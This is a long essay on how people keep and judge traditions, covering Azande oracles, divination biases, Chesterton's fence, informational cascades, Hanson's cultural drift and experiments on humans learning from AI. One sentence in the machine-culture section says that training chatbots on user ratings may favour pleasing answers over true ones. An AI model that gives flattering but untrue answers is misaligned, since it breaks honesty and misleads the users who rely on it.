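The Azande of central Africa asked a poison oracle about adultery and witchcraft by feeding poison to a chicken and watching whether it died. *Divination* (Hong, 2025) quotes an example from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The questioner told the oracle to kill the first chicken if a man had committed adultery, and it died. He then told the oracle to spare a second chicken if this verdict was true, and it lived, which made the verdict valid. The verdict would not have counted if both birds had died or both had lived.

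Hong admires this design because it prevents poison that is too strong or too weak from deciding the case. If the poison kills a chicken with probability *p*, whatever the question, the two verdicts are equally likely. A guilty verdict requires the first bird to die and the second to live, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and an innocent verdict requires the reverse, which has the same probability. If the poison kills 70% of chickens, 21% of consultations find the man guilty, 21% find him innocent, and the other 58% give no verdict. The mathematician John von Neumann later proposed the same method for getting a fair result from a biased coin.

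The Azande oracle was therefore as random as a fair coin, and about half its verdicts would be wrong. The second test checked whether its answers were consistent, but a random oracle that passes this test is no more accurate than an untested one.

Evans-Pritchard reports that when events contradicted a verdict, the Azande might say that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, that the poison was old, or that witchcraft had interfered. All of these explanations assume that the oracle works if people use it properly, and the last turns a failure into more evidence of witchcraft. Many questions also had answers that no one could check later. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle while he lived there and found it as good a way as any to make decisions, which is plausible for everyday choices where either option would do.

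Other peoples explain contradictions in similar ways. Hong and Henrich mention the Santal of South Asia, who looked for a witch by planting twigs. If the twigs gave different answers, people suspected the witch was hiding. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes how Mambila diviners, who use spiders, treat contradictory answers as a reason to explore new possibilities.

### Careful clients

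People who use oracles are not especially gullible. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 villagers of the Wa and Yi peoples in south-west China, and 96% thought some diviners were better than others. All 16 people they asked about consulting several diviners compared it to consulting several doctors. But they doubt only individual diviners, so a client who leaves a bad one looks for a better one without questioning the method.

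The tests that clients use often can't expose a useless method. A Yi diviner reads bubbles around an egg yolk in water to work out which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A doubtful client can ask a second diviner to burn a sheep's shoulder blade and say whether that sacrifice will work. If the cracks look bad, the client starts again, repeating the process until they look good. If half of all bones look good, about 94% of clients will get confirmation within four attempts.

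Hong retells the case of a schoolboy among the Gisu of Uganda who fell ill and consulted a diviner. The diviner suggested ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft by one of several women, and the boy rejected every suggestion. He later admitted that he suspected witchcraft himself and that one of the women named might be responsible, but he had wanted the diviner to find this out without help. His test was demanding, but a diviner could have passed it by guessing what he already believed.

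Clients also look for signs that nobody has interfered with the answer. Ahern and Boyer, two anthropologists whose work Hong reviews, argue that successful methods provide such signs. Boyer uses the term "ostensive detachment" for methods in which the diviner visibly has no control over the result. Some clients travel to distant diviners who have not heard the local gossip. So if the cracks in a bone really are random, that randomness might help hunters and also gives people a reason to trust the bone about illness, though an impartial answer can still be uninformative.

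### How beliefs stay too high

Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works. Only 9% said it never works, but the average answer was 64%, so they evidently knew that it sometimes fails. Their estimate may even be a fair count of how often things turned out well afterwards, since many of the patients, like those whom doctors bled, would have recovered anyway.

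In their computer model, each person's belief is *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* counts successes and *β* counts failures. The counts start with a person's intuitions, then grow with what they hear from others, what they see others do and what happens to them. The simulated people cannot tell a real success from luck. Hong and Henrich identify three ways in which belief can rise above the true success rate:

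- **Intuition.** In simulations of a method that succeeded 10% of the time, belief averaged 11% when people started with almost no expectations, and 34% when they started as if they had already seen 20 successes. Each generation begins with the same intuition, so the evidence never wears it away.
- **Unreported failures.** This is the bias that flattered the diet book described earlier. If a method succeeds at rate *r* and a share *θ* of its failures go unmentioned, it appears to succeed at rate *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *θ*)).
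- **Other people's actions.** Someone consults a diviner if the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost. If a cure is worth ten times the price of the sacrifice, it makes sense to pay even with a belief of only 11%. Neighbours who see everyone paying may conclude that everyone is confident.

The third effect was small in the simulations that tested it alone. Average belief was 9% when the benefit was five times the cost and about 14% when it was ten times. The model shows that trust can survive without anyone being foolish, but not how much each effect matters in a real village.

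The evidence for the second effect is better. People in China used dreams, numbers and other signs to predict a baby's sex. A guess is right about half the time, but Hong and a colleague found that about 90% of the predictions in historical texts were correct. If writers recorded every success, they must have left out about eight of every nine failures. Some may also have invented successes.

### Rain that comes in the end

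Unlike a verdict of witchcraft, rain is easy to check, and Chinese officials kept written records. Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024), in *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, ask why rainmaking rites nevertheless lasted, sometimes for millennia. They argue that people really did expect the rites to bring rain, although many scholars have concluded otherwise.

The timing of the rites could have made them look effective. People want rain most during a drought, and every drought ends. Suppose that each week of a drought has a 25% chance of rain, and that officials perform rites for up to four weeks. Rain will follow in 68% of droughts even if the rites do nothing, so an official could keep perfect records and still conclude that they work. He would learn more by comparing his district with one that held no rites during the same drought, but he might not find one.

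Hong and Henrich add that the Chinese records probably leave out many failed attempts. An official who had led an unsuccessful rite had little reason to record it.

### Benefits that users cannot detect

An oracle can also help by settling arguments. A family that can't agree where to build a house may accept a diviner's choice because no relative made it. Hong and Henrich accept that divination has such effects, but point out that most of them depend on people believing the answers. Greek generals went on repeating their sacrifices even after a favourable sign, which makes more sense if they wanted to know whether to fight than if they only wanted to encourage their troops.

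The same trust does harm when it matters whether the answer is true. Doctors near the Yi and Wa villages told Hong and Henrich that some patients tried traditional healing first and reached hospital late, for example after their appendicitis had become acute. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, a woman whom diviners blamed for an illness or death could lose her marriage and have to leave the village.

A hunter would struggle to tell whether his bone was helping. Suppose he has a 36% chance of a kill when he follows the bone and a 25% chance when he follows his own judgement. This is a large benefit, but to have a good chance of detecting it he would need about 270 hunts of each kind, and he would have to choose at random which hunts to ignore the bone on. If the caribou then took up a regular route, following the bone would begin to reduce his catch, but the bone would crack as it had before, so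 the cracks would not show him that anything had changed.

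## Chesterton's fence: when to keep a practice nobody can explain

A hunter who cannot tell whether the bone helps him still has to decide whether to keep consulting it, as does anyone who inherits a practice that nobody can explain. The best-known advice comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in his essay collection *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he comes back able to say what the fence is for, the second reformer says, "I may allow you to destroy it". People now call this rule Chesterton's fence.

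### What Chesterton claimed

Chesterton's rule is that a reformer has to learn the purpose of an arrangement before judging it. He does not say that old arrangements are wise or should stay. A person who knows how an arrangement arose may decide that its purpose was bad or has become bad, or that the arrangement no longer serves it, and any of these would justify removing it. Chesterton thinks Joan of Arc had the best right to stop wearing skirts because she knew why women wore them.

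Chesterton argues that whoever built a fence had "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing for somebody". If the fence looks completely pointless to us, we have probably overlooked something, unless we assume that our ancestors were all fools. He then applies this argument to the family household, which he thought people were abandoning without asking what it did for them.

The rule works well for arrangements that people designed or still understand, such as the Balinese planting calendar, but badly for practices that spread by selection. Suppose a reformer comes to the bean valley and asks why people put ash in the jars. Somebody who remembers the grandmother tells him that it keeps the beans warm. He knows that it doesn't and that beans don't need to be warm. He has done what Chesterton asked, so he throws out the ash, and the weevils return.

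A miller who asked a Mexican cook why she put lime in her maize could have been misled, because the cook would have talked about hulls and dough and not about pellagra, which the lime helped prevent. The reason people give for a practice can differ from what it does for them. A reformer therefore has to find out what happens without the practice, which may require measurements as well as history.

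### Burke and Hayek

The politician Edmund Burke made a stronger claim in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He wrote that each man's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He praised thinkers who look for the wisdom hidden in inherited opinions instead of attacking them. On this view, someone who has looked hard for a custom's purpose and found none should still hesitate to drop it, because his judgement is probably worse than the judgement that went into the custom.

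In *Rules and Order* (1973), the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that people follow many rules they could not state. These rules spread because groups that followed them did better than other groups, and nobody needed to foresee the benefit. This is close to Henrich's account of traditions. Unlike Chesterton's argument, it covers the ash, because it does not require that anyone ever had a good reason for the practice.

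Chesterton would have a reformer in the bean valley ask why people began using ash. Burke would have him also give weight to the number of households that had kept using it. On Hayek's argument, he might ask whether households or villages without ash had ever competed with those that used it, and how they fared.

### Why many followers may add little evidence

Legal scholars have examined these claims closely because judges must often decide how much weight to give past decisions and customs. In *Due Process Traditionalism*, Cass Sunstein writes that the most ambitious defence of tradition, associated with Burke and Hayek, is that many minds have accepted it. In *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, Adrian Vermeule (2007) explains that this defence might work by counting each person who followed a tradition as having voted for it, so that Condorcet's calculation about majorities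 applies.

Both find problems with counting followers as votes. The voters have to be answering the same question. A cook who kept using lime because it made good dough was judging the dough, so thousands of cooks like her add nothing to what we know about pellagra. Sunstein adds that the followers may all share the same bias, in which case having more of them only makes people more confident in the mistake.

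Vermeule also uses the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's reply to admirers of ancient wisdom, which is that people today know more than earlier generations did because they can see how those generations' decisions turned out. This is a good reply where somebody recorded the results and had something to compare them with. A Tukanoan woman can draw on more generations of cooking than her great-grandmother could, but if nobody has ever left out the resting step, she can't learn from them what happens without it.

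Copying causes the most trouble because copiers add no independent judgement. Suppose each new household in a village receives a private sign of which of two methods is better, and the sign is right 60% of the time. The households choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose. If the first two choose the same method, the third should choose it too, even if its own sign favours the other, because two signs outweigh one. Every later household is in the same position. Economists call this an informational cascade.

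With these numbers, the village settles on the worse method with probability 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 31%. So a village of 101 households that all agree is right about 69% of the time, while the majority of 101 independent judges would be right 98% of the time by Condorcet's calculation. Each household in the cascade still acts sensibly, since copying improves its own chances.

If people follow a tradition because they sensibly distrust their own judgement, their following it gives later generations very little information about whether it is sound. Vermeule calls this the Burkean paradox. He grants that copying can make a group more accurate when the person copied is a much better judge than the rest, as a Fijian wise woman may be. He also says that a cascade of copying can break easily when new information arrives, because it rests on so few judgements. He thinks cascades last longer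 in the courts, since a higher court seldom takes up a question on which the lower courts agree. A village where everybody follows the same custom has a similar problem, because nobody produces the information that would break the cascade.

Ferejohn (2010) complains that scholars who use this argument focus too much on adding up opinions and too little on whether anybody has a reason to gather information and share it. Vermeule (2009), in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, likewise lists free-riding as one way a larger group can judge worse, since each member can leave gathering information to others.

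The objection about copying is weaker against Hayek's argument. The spread of ash in the bean valley carried information even though the couples were copying, because they copied only households with full jars. Ferejohn still calls Hayek's selection arguments fragile and contested. They work only if people do things differently, results affect who gets copied, and conditions last. Vermeule makes this last point about law. Even if judges' decisions move steadily towards the best rule, that rule may change faster than they can approach it.

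He also objects to Burke's comparison. A judge who sets aside past decisions need not rely on his own reason alone, because he can defer to a legislature, which also draws on many minds. Likewise, people who abandon a traditional practice today can often rely on more than their own reason. In Mozambique, the alternative to the three-day rule for cassava was the wetting method, which scientists had tested by measuring the cyanide.

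Many defenders of tradition would accept this. Vermeule quotes the legal scholar David Strauss, who asks only that people give past practices the benefit of the doubt and lets them drop a practice when they are quite confident it is wrong. How confident they need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### An illustrative decision rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a practice takes a household *k* days of work a year, and the household plans *T* years ahead. With probability *q*, the practice has a hidden use worth *L* days of work a year. If the use is real and the household drops the practice, *D* years pass before anybody notices and restores it.

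If the practice has no use, dropping it saves *k* for all *T* years. If it does have a use, dropping it saves *k* for only *D* years and loses *L* in each of them. On average, then, the household should drop the practice when

*k*[(1 − *q*)*T* + *qD*] > *qLD*

Take a practice that costs one day a year (*k* = 1), a period of 20 years (*T* = 20), a 10% chance of a hidden use (*q* = 0.1) and a use worth 20 days a year (*L* = 20):

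| Years before anyone restores it (*D*) | Expected saving in days | Expected loss in days | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.2 | 4 | Drop it |
| 10 | 19 | 20 | Keep it, just |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | Keep it |

Keeping the practice becomes the better choice when a mistake would last longer than about nine and a half years. The rows differ only in how long that would be. If the household would notice within two years, it should keep the practice only if the chance of a hidden use is above 34%. If it would not notice for 20 years, a chance above 5% is enough. Experimenting with the ash is therefore fairly safe, since the household can see the result in the jars every spring. Experimenting with the resting step for cassava is much less safe, because chronic poisoning is hard to trace.

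The rule assumes that the harm ends once the practice is restored, but konzo paralyses people for life. Suppose dropping a useful practice also causes a permanent injury that the household would give 200 days of work to avoid. This adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 days to the expected loss. Even if people notice the harm within two years, the loss is then 24 days and the saving 18.2, so they should keep the practice. The rule also assumes that somebody still knows how to restore the practice, as Balinese farmers did.

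A village can often do better by having a few households drop a practice than by having everyone keep it or everyone drop it. Suppose 100 households each spend a day a year on a practice that has a 90% chance of being useless. If it is useful, a household that drops it loses 19 days a year. If they all dropped it together, a mistake would go unnoticed for 20 years, and they would lose an average of 20 days each compared with keeping it, or 2,000 in total. Now suppose ten households drop it while 90 carry on, and comparing the two groups shows within four years whether it was useful. If it was, the ten lose 760 days between them. If it wasn't, they save 40 days during the trial, and then all 100 save a day a year for the remaining 16 years, for a total of 1,640 days. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1,640 − 0.1 × 760, or 1,400 days. Ten households may be too few to show a rare harm, in which case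 the trial would have to be larger or longer.

The hardest number to estimate is *q*. Nobody has counted how many traditions help, so there is no general rate to start from. *L* is also hard to estimate for someone who cannot think of any use for the practice, and she could justify keeping anything by imagining a large enough *L*.

If the practice above also has a 10% chance of doing unnoticed harm worth 20 days a year, dropping it saves another 0.1 × 20 × 20 = 40 days on average. That cancels the expected loss in the bottom row of the table, so the household should drop the practice to save the work. An argument for caution therefore needs some evidence that the practice is more likely to have an unnoticed benefit than an unnoticed harm. Seventy Fijian mothers avoiding the most poisonous fish on the reef is evidence of this kind. A long history is not enough, since people bled the sick for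 2,000 years.

### Fences that protect injustice

The rule above adds up a custom's burdens and benefits as if they all fell on one household. Often the people who bear the burdens are not the people who benefit. If women do the extra day's work and men get the hidden benefit, the rule can favour keeping a custom that makes every woman in the village worse off.

Chesterton can answer part of this objection. Once a reformer learns that the purpose of a food taboo is to save the meat for men, he can call the purpose bad and remove the taboo. But the women go without meat while he investigates. Those who benefit from a custom may also be the ones who can explain it, and they have no reason to hurry. Some people who want to remove an arrangement also understand it. Chesterton mocks Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, for leaving her family when she says she is unfit to bring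 up her children. But a wife may understand very well what a household is for and still object to what she has to give up for it.

*Against Tradition* argues that people should not define rights by asking what a community has traditionally done, because "Traditions should be assessed, not replicated." *Burkean Minimalism* (Sunstein, 2006), which is about how judges should interpret the American constitution, says the case for following tradition is strongest where established traditions are generally just, useful or at least acceptable. This is a sensible limit, but applying it requires somebody to judge the traditions. The people a custom harms are usually a better source for that judgement than the custom's age.

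### Fences with no purpose

Chesterton assumes that somebody had a reason for the practice. Many customs probably began without one, or for a reason unrelated to what they now do. Some Fijian women's avoidance of freshwater eel may be an example. A reformer who had to find the purpose of such a custom before dropping it might never find one.

The decision rule allows him to drop the practice after a careful search finds no use for it, which Chesterton would not have allowed. Finding nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed. Suppose he starts with a 10% chance that the practice has a hidden use, and that his search would find a real use 80% of the time. If he finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. Even if a mistake would last 20 years, the expected loss is now under 9 days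 and the expected saving is 20, so he should drop the practice.

The calculation depends on the 80% being realistic. Asking three people over lunch hardly changes the odds. Before 1900, even the most careful search for a use of nixtamalization would have failed, because nobody knew that vitamins existed.

### The reversal test

People may also defend a practice simply because they are used to it, which psychologists call status quo bias. One source of this bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when the researchers described it as letting 400 people die. Changing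 a custom usually brings both gains and losses, so people who overweight losses will tend to reject changes that would help them.

In *Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Bostrom and Ord suggest a way to detect the bias. If somebody thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, they would ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present amount is better than any close to it. Most possible amounts are not the best, so she should be able to explain why this one is. If she can't, she may simply prefer what she is used to. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for arguments about raising human intelligence, whose opponents seldom wanted to lower it.

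The test applies to the resting step for cassava. Suppose a cook thinks two days of rest are better than either one or three. She could justify this by explaining that one day leaves the bread tasteless and three days spoil it. If she had no explanation, she might still be right, but there would be reason to rest one batch for three days and measure the cyanide.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several good reasons for preferring the present amount. Switching may cost more than it gains, as it might if the United States adopted metric units. A change may risk a large loss for a small gain. Or evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body. This last reason resembles the argument from selection for keeping traditions, and their doubts about it apply to traditions too:

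- **Conditions change.** A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them when it is plentiful.
- **Costs change.** Large heads once made birth more dangerous than they do now that doctors can perform caesareans.
- **Trial and error misses things.** Evolution may never have tried the better version.
- **Reproductive success is not well-being.** A trait can spread without making anybody's life better.

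The reversal test suits quantities, such as days of rest or hours of work. For a practice that, like a fence, is either there or not, one can ask instead whether a similar village without it should adopt it. Anyone who would advise the first village to keep the practice but the second not to adopt it should be able to name a difference between them, such as the burden of switching.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

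While Chesterton warned people who were removing old customs, the economist Robin Hanson worries about the customs that replace them. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that selection between cultures used to keep customs useful but has now largely stopped doing so. This selection needs many different cultures, strong pressure on those with bad customs, and change slow enough for the pressure to take effect.

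According to Overcoming Bias' *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. They changed reluctantly, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon wiped it out and another took its place. Since then most have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and finally into one culture that elites share across the world. Cultures now hardly ever die out. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change values for reasons that have little to do with whether the new values help a society last. The post compares this to driving too fast for the bends in the road.

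Hanson worries that shared norms, such as those about family, work and death, are getting worse, and one person can hardly change them alone. Companies, by contrast, can easily try different tools and methods, and he thinks these are improving faster than ever. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, compares this to biology, where he thinks competition between species matters more than competition within them.

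Hanson's main example is the birth rate. If it stays low, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would take over in a few centuries. A group of one million that doubled every 20 years would indeed pass eight billion after 260 years, but it might not keep doubling as it grew, lost members and ran out of farmland. Hanson also lists mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation as possible results of drift, but each has other plausible causes and he does not try to separate them.

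If Hanson is right, the arguments of Burke and Hayek give little support to a custom that is only 40 years old, because selection has had no time to act on it. They give more support to older customs, but only under the conditions in which people tested those customs. Hanson offers no easy solution. Dividing the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would have what he calls "obviously severe costs".

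One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that drift is the wrong word, because the process looks more like selection at two competing levels. A custom such as having fewer children can spread within a society because people who adopt it do well and others copy them, even if the society then shrinks. This seems a better description, and it implies that the problem is harder to solve, since each person has a good reason to adopt the custom.

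Another reader of Overcoming Bias asked why anyone should defend today's values against drift when earlier drift produced them. Hanson gives a partial answer in his essay, that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need customs that allow them to have descendants. This will not persuade someone who cares more about how people live than about whose descendants they are. A third reader thought that some people can predict the long-term effects of social changes fairly well, and that the problem is nobody hears them.

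Harmful traditions suggest a further objection to Hanson's account, which depends on selection between peasant cultures having been quick and reliable. Selection did not end the Fore funerals or the custom of throwing away colostrum. If it was usually that weak, modern societies have lost less than he thinks.

Modern societies can also test some new customs faster than selection could, if someone can measure the harm within a few years. Norms about marriage and children would be much harder to test in a trial, because the participants would need to grow up, have families and grow old before anyone knew the result.

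## What people do with solutions found by machines

People used to get new practices from other people or from their own experiments, but now they also get some from machines. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann, Derex, Henrich and colleagues, 2023) argues that machines now take part in the variation, copying and selection of practices.

- **Variation.** AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. Its successor learned without any human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, so it could find moves that human players had missed.
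- **Copying.** Chatbots learn from human writing and pass on what they have learned, much as a teacher does.
- **Selection.** Recommender systems influence which people, products and ideas a person comes across. People also select among machines, because companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings. This may favour answers that please people over answers that are true, much as patients may favour the healer with the better performance.

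The paper also suggests that people may have less need for theories. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could lead scientists to collect more data for the next program instead of refining their ideas about how atoms interact. People would then rely on more things whose workings even specialists don't understand. This is a conjecture, and the framework mostly sorts the possible effects of machines without estimating how large those effects would be.

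### An experiment with machine discoveries

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep using a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links, and each link won or lost points. Someone who always took the best available link could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. The links worth 400 lay behind at least three losses of 50, so a player who accepted those losses first could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. Players could see only the links leading from their current point, and most people avoid losses.

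The researchers recruited 1,155 people online and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first eight players were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error, and all later players were people. In the five minutes allowed for practice, a person could try six of the game's networks, while a machine could try 1,000.

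Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and then tried each network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Nobody got the same network twice, so they had to learn a general rule.

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and it lasted to the final generation in nine of them and died out in the other six. In the generation that learned directly from machines, people scored about 405 points more than those in the populations without machines. Three generations later the difference was about 229 points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 407.

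People can keep using a machine's discovery without the machine, but some populations lose it over time. If the nine remaining populations kept losing the strategy at the same rate, about five would still have it after another three generations. Henrich's model of skill suggests that larger populations would be better at keeping it.

Players also wrote descriptions of their strategies, which the next generation did not see. In the populations that began with machines, 30% to 50% of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. These people had worked out the rule from watching moves, and they could apply it to new networks. Many of the rest may not have used the strategy at all, so they were not necessarily following it blindly.

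The researchers had adjusted the task to suit their question, because in pilot experiments people found simple strategies without machines and could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Learners could also easily see that the machines did well. With three machines among eight players, about 98% of the first learners would have had at least one machine among their five choices, and 90% chose one. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines made no lasting difference when learners chose their teachers at random.

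The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* reports that in an earlier experiment by the same group, people could imitate a better but unintuitive solution from an AI, but later learners did not adopt it. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe AlphaFold as a discovery that people have not been able to learn for themselves, so they still need the machine to get its answers.

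### Go after AlphaGo

Superhuman Go programs have existed for ten years, and professional players record their games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the study compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the best move according to KataGo, a superhuman program.

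The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that created a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' index of quality than a move that followed a known one. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

Memorising the program's moves would not explain all of the players' improvement. About 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice, and quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before, and even in moves made just after an opponent had left the program's preferred line. This resembles the test of understanding used with the Hadza bow-makers, since a player who has only memorised answers should do badly when something changes.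 The players may still be unable to say why their moves are good.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the improvement came so suddenly after decades of little change that another cause seems unlikely.

Better play may have come with less variety. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It found that after the programs arrived, players created new patterns but concentrated on fewer of them, especially the most skilled players.

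Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Variety reached its low points in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Beheim calls the programs' influence modest and short-lived. A brief burst of change could also mean that players switched to new openings once and then kept them. Players could also learn little from programs about the first two moves, since eight pairs of moves account for 90% of all the games.

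Go players also deferred to authority before they had machines to consult. Beheim describes a popular eighth move that had a respectable record of wins. It vanished from professional play shortly after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily by reproducing the programs' moves, and that Lee Sedol thinks imitation has destroyed the art of the game. It also reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI over 37% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of imitation, because Shin and colleagues found a 40% match in games going back to 1950, though the two figures may not count the same moves. The programs have also helped women, who were long excluded from elite training.

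### Rogers' paradox with an AI

AlphaGo's successor learned Go by playing, but chatbots learn largely from what people write. If people learn from chatbots in turn, people and chatbots may all end up copying one another. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) studies this by adding an AI to Rogers' model, in which copying takes less effort than learning firsthand and spreads without making the population better off.

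The model has 1,000 people and one right way to behave, which changes with a probability of 1% at each step. People who behave the right way have a 93% chance of surviving, compared with 85% for the others, and newcomers take over the learning habits of the survivors. Someone who learns alone has a 0.66 chance of success, which a penalty for learning reduces to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. After accounting for deaths, a population of such people settles at about 58% with the right behaviour (0.627 × 0.93).

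People can also ask the AI without penalty. After each step, the AI's chance of being right is set to equal the share of people who are right. The population still settles at 58%, because as more people rely on the AI, fewer find out when the world has changed, and the AI's answers get worse.

Collins and colleagues then changed the model in several ways:

| Change | Effect on the share of people who are right |
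| --- | --- |
| People cannot use the AI when learning alone has better odds | None, though people use the AI much less |
| People check the AI's answer and learn alone if it is wrong | Rises, but less if the world changes very fast |
| The AI updates its knowledge rarely | Falls, especially if the world changes fast |
| The AI investigates cheaply and usually succeeds | Can rise substantially |
| The AI investigates cheaply but often fails | Falls, unless people check its answers |
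| Each use of the AI makes the user worse at learning alone | Falls below the level that checking had reached |

Checking helps this much partly because it is easy in the model. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and a person learning alone succeeds 62.7% of the time. If she recognises every wrong answer from the AI and then learns alone, she is right with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.373, or 85%. If she noticed only half of the wrong answers, she would be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.627 = 73% of the time. If she noticed none, like a cook who can't taste the cyanide in her bread, she would be right 60% of the time.

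In the version where the AI weakens its users, each use multiplies a person's chance of succeeding when learning alone by 0.9, so the chance falls from 63% to 37% after five uses and to 22% after ten. The population recovers if people phase out the AI. It also does well if people can learn from each other, which costs more but does not weaken them, because they come to prefer human teachers.

Both the factor of 0.9 and the way the loss works are assumptions. The model also has only one AI, which never gives reasons, and one behaviour, which is either right or wrong. An AI that explained its answers might make people better at learning alone, a possibility that Collins and colleagues leave for later work.

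### AI that helps and AI that replaces

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from Henrich's model of skill, in which *α* is how far learners typically fall short of the master and *β* is how widely their results vary.

Zhong and colleagues compare using AI as a complement, where a person asks for suggestions but does most of the work, with using it as a substitute, where the person lets it produce nearly everything. They assume that both uses reduce the error *α* and the scatter *β*, and that substitution reduces both more.

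Henrich's formula for the change in average skill shows what follows. Take a skill of difficulty seven and 1,000 learners. In one of the paper's examples, the complement cuts error by 20% and scatter by 5%, and the substitute cuts both by half. Measured in units of the original *β*, the results are:

| How people learn | How far the average learner falls below the master | Change in average skill per generation if everyone does this |
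| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| AI as a complement | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| AI as a substitute | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Each person does best by using AI as a substitute, but a population that does so improves most slowly. In the paper's simulation, the group using AI as a substitute was ahead at first, but the group using it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations. When everyone could copy everyone else's way of using AI, substitution took over.

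Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. When people had 85% of their contacts within their own group, the groups that used AI as a complement had time to outperform the others, which then copied them. Over many runs with other settings, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of contacts were within the group. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and using a variety of AI models. But strong boundaries also slow the spread of useful discoveries between groups.

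The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. In another of the paper's examples, the complement cuts error by 20% and scatter by 50%, and the substitute cuts them by 30% and 75%. By Henrich's formula, the same skill would decline by 1.9 per generation with the complement and 3.0 with the substitute, but would still grow without AI. For a harder skill, substitution could slow the decline. At difficulty nine, 1,000 learners without AI lose 1.5 per generation, and a substitute that halves both error and scatter halves that loss.

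The model also assumes that the AI never discovers anything, so all progress comes from unusually good human learners. This assumption may suit a chatbot that writes competent, similar essays, but not AlphaGo. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have cited Henrich's model far more than they have tested it, and that people using AI might complete each round of learning faster.

### Performance after the help ends

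Several experiments have measured something close to the weakening that Collins and colleagues assumed. Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who answered reading-comprehension questions with an AI's help to a control group who worked alone. After the researchers took the AI away, the 85 people who had used it solved 76% of the last three questions, compared with 89% for the 83 who had not. The AI users also skipped more questions. The gap of 13 percentage points is a little over a third of the standard deviation among the AI users, so the effect was modest, but it appeared quickly. The researchers had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with mathematical problems.

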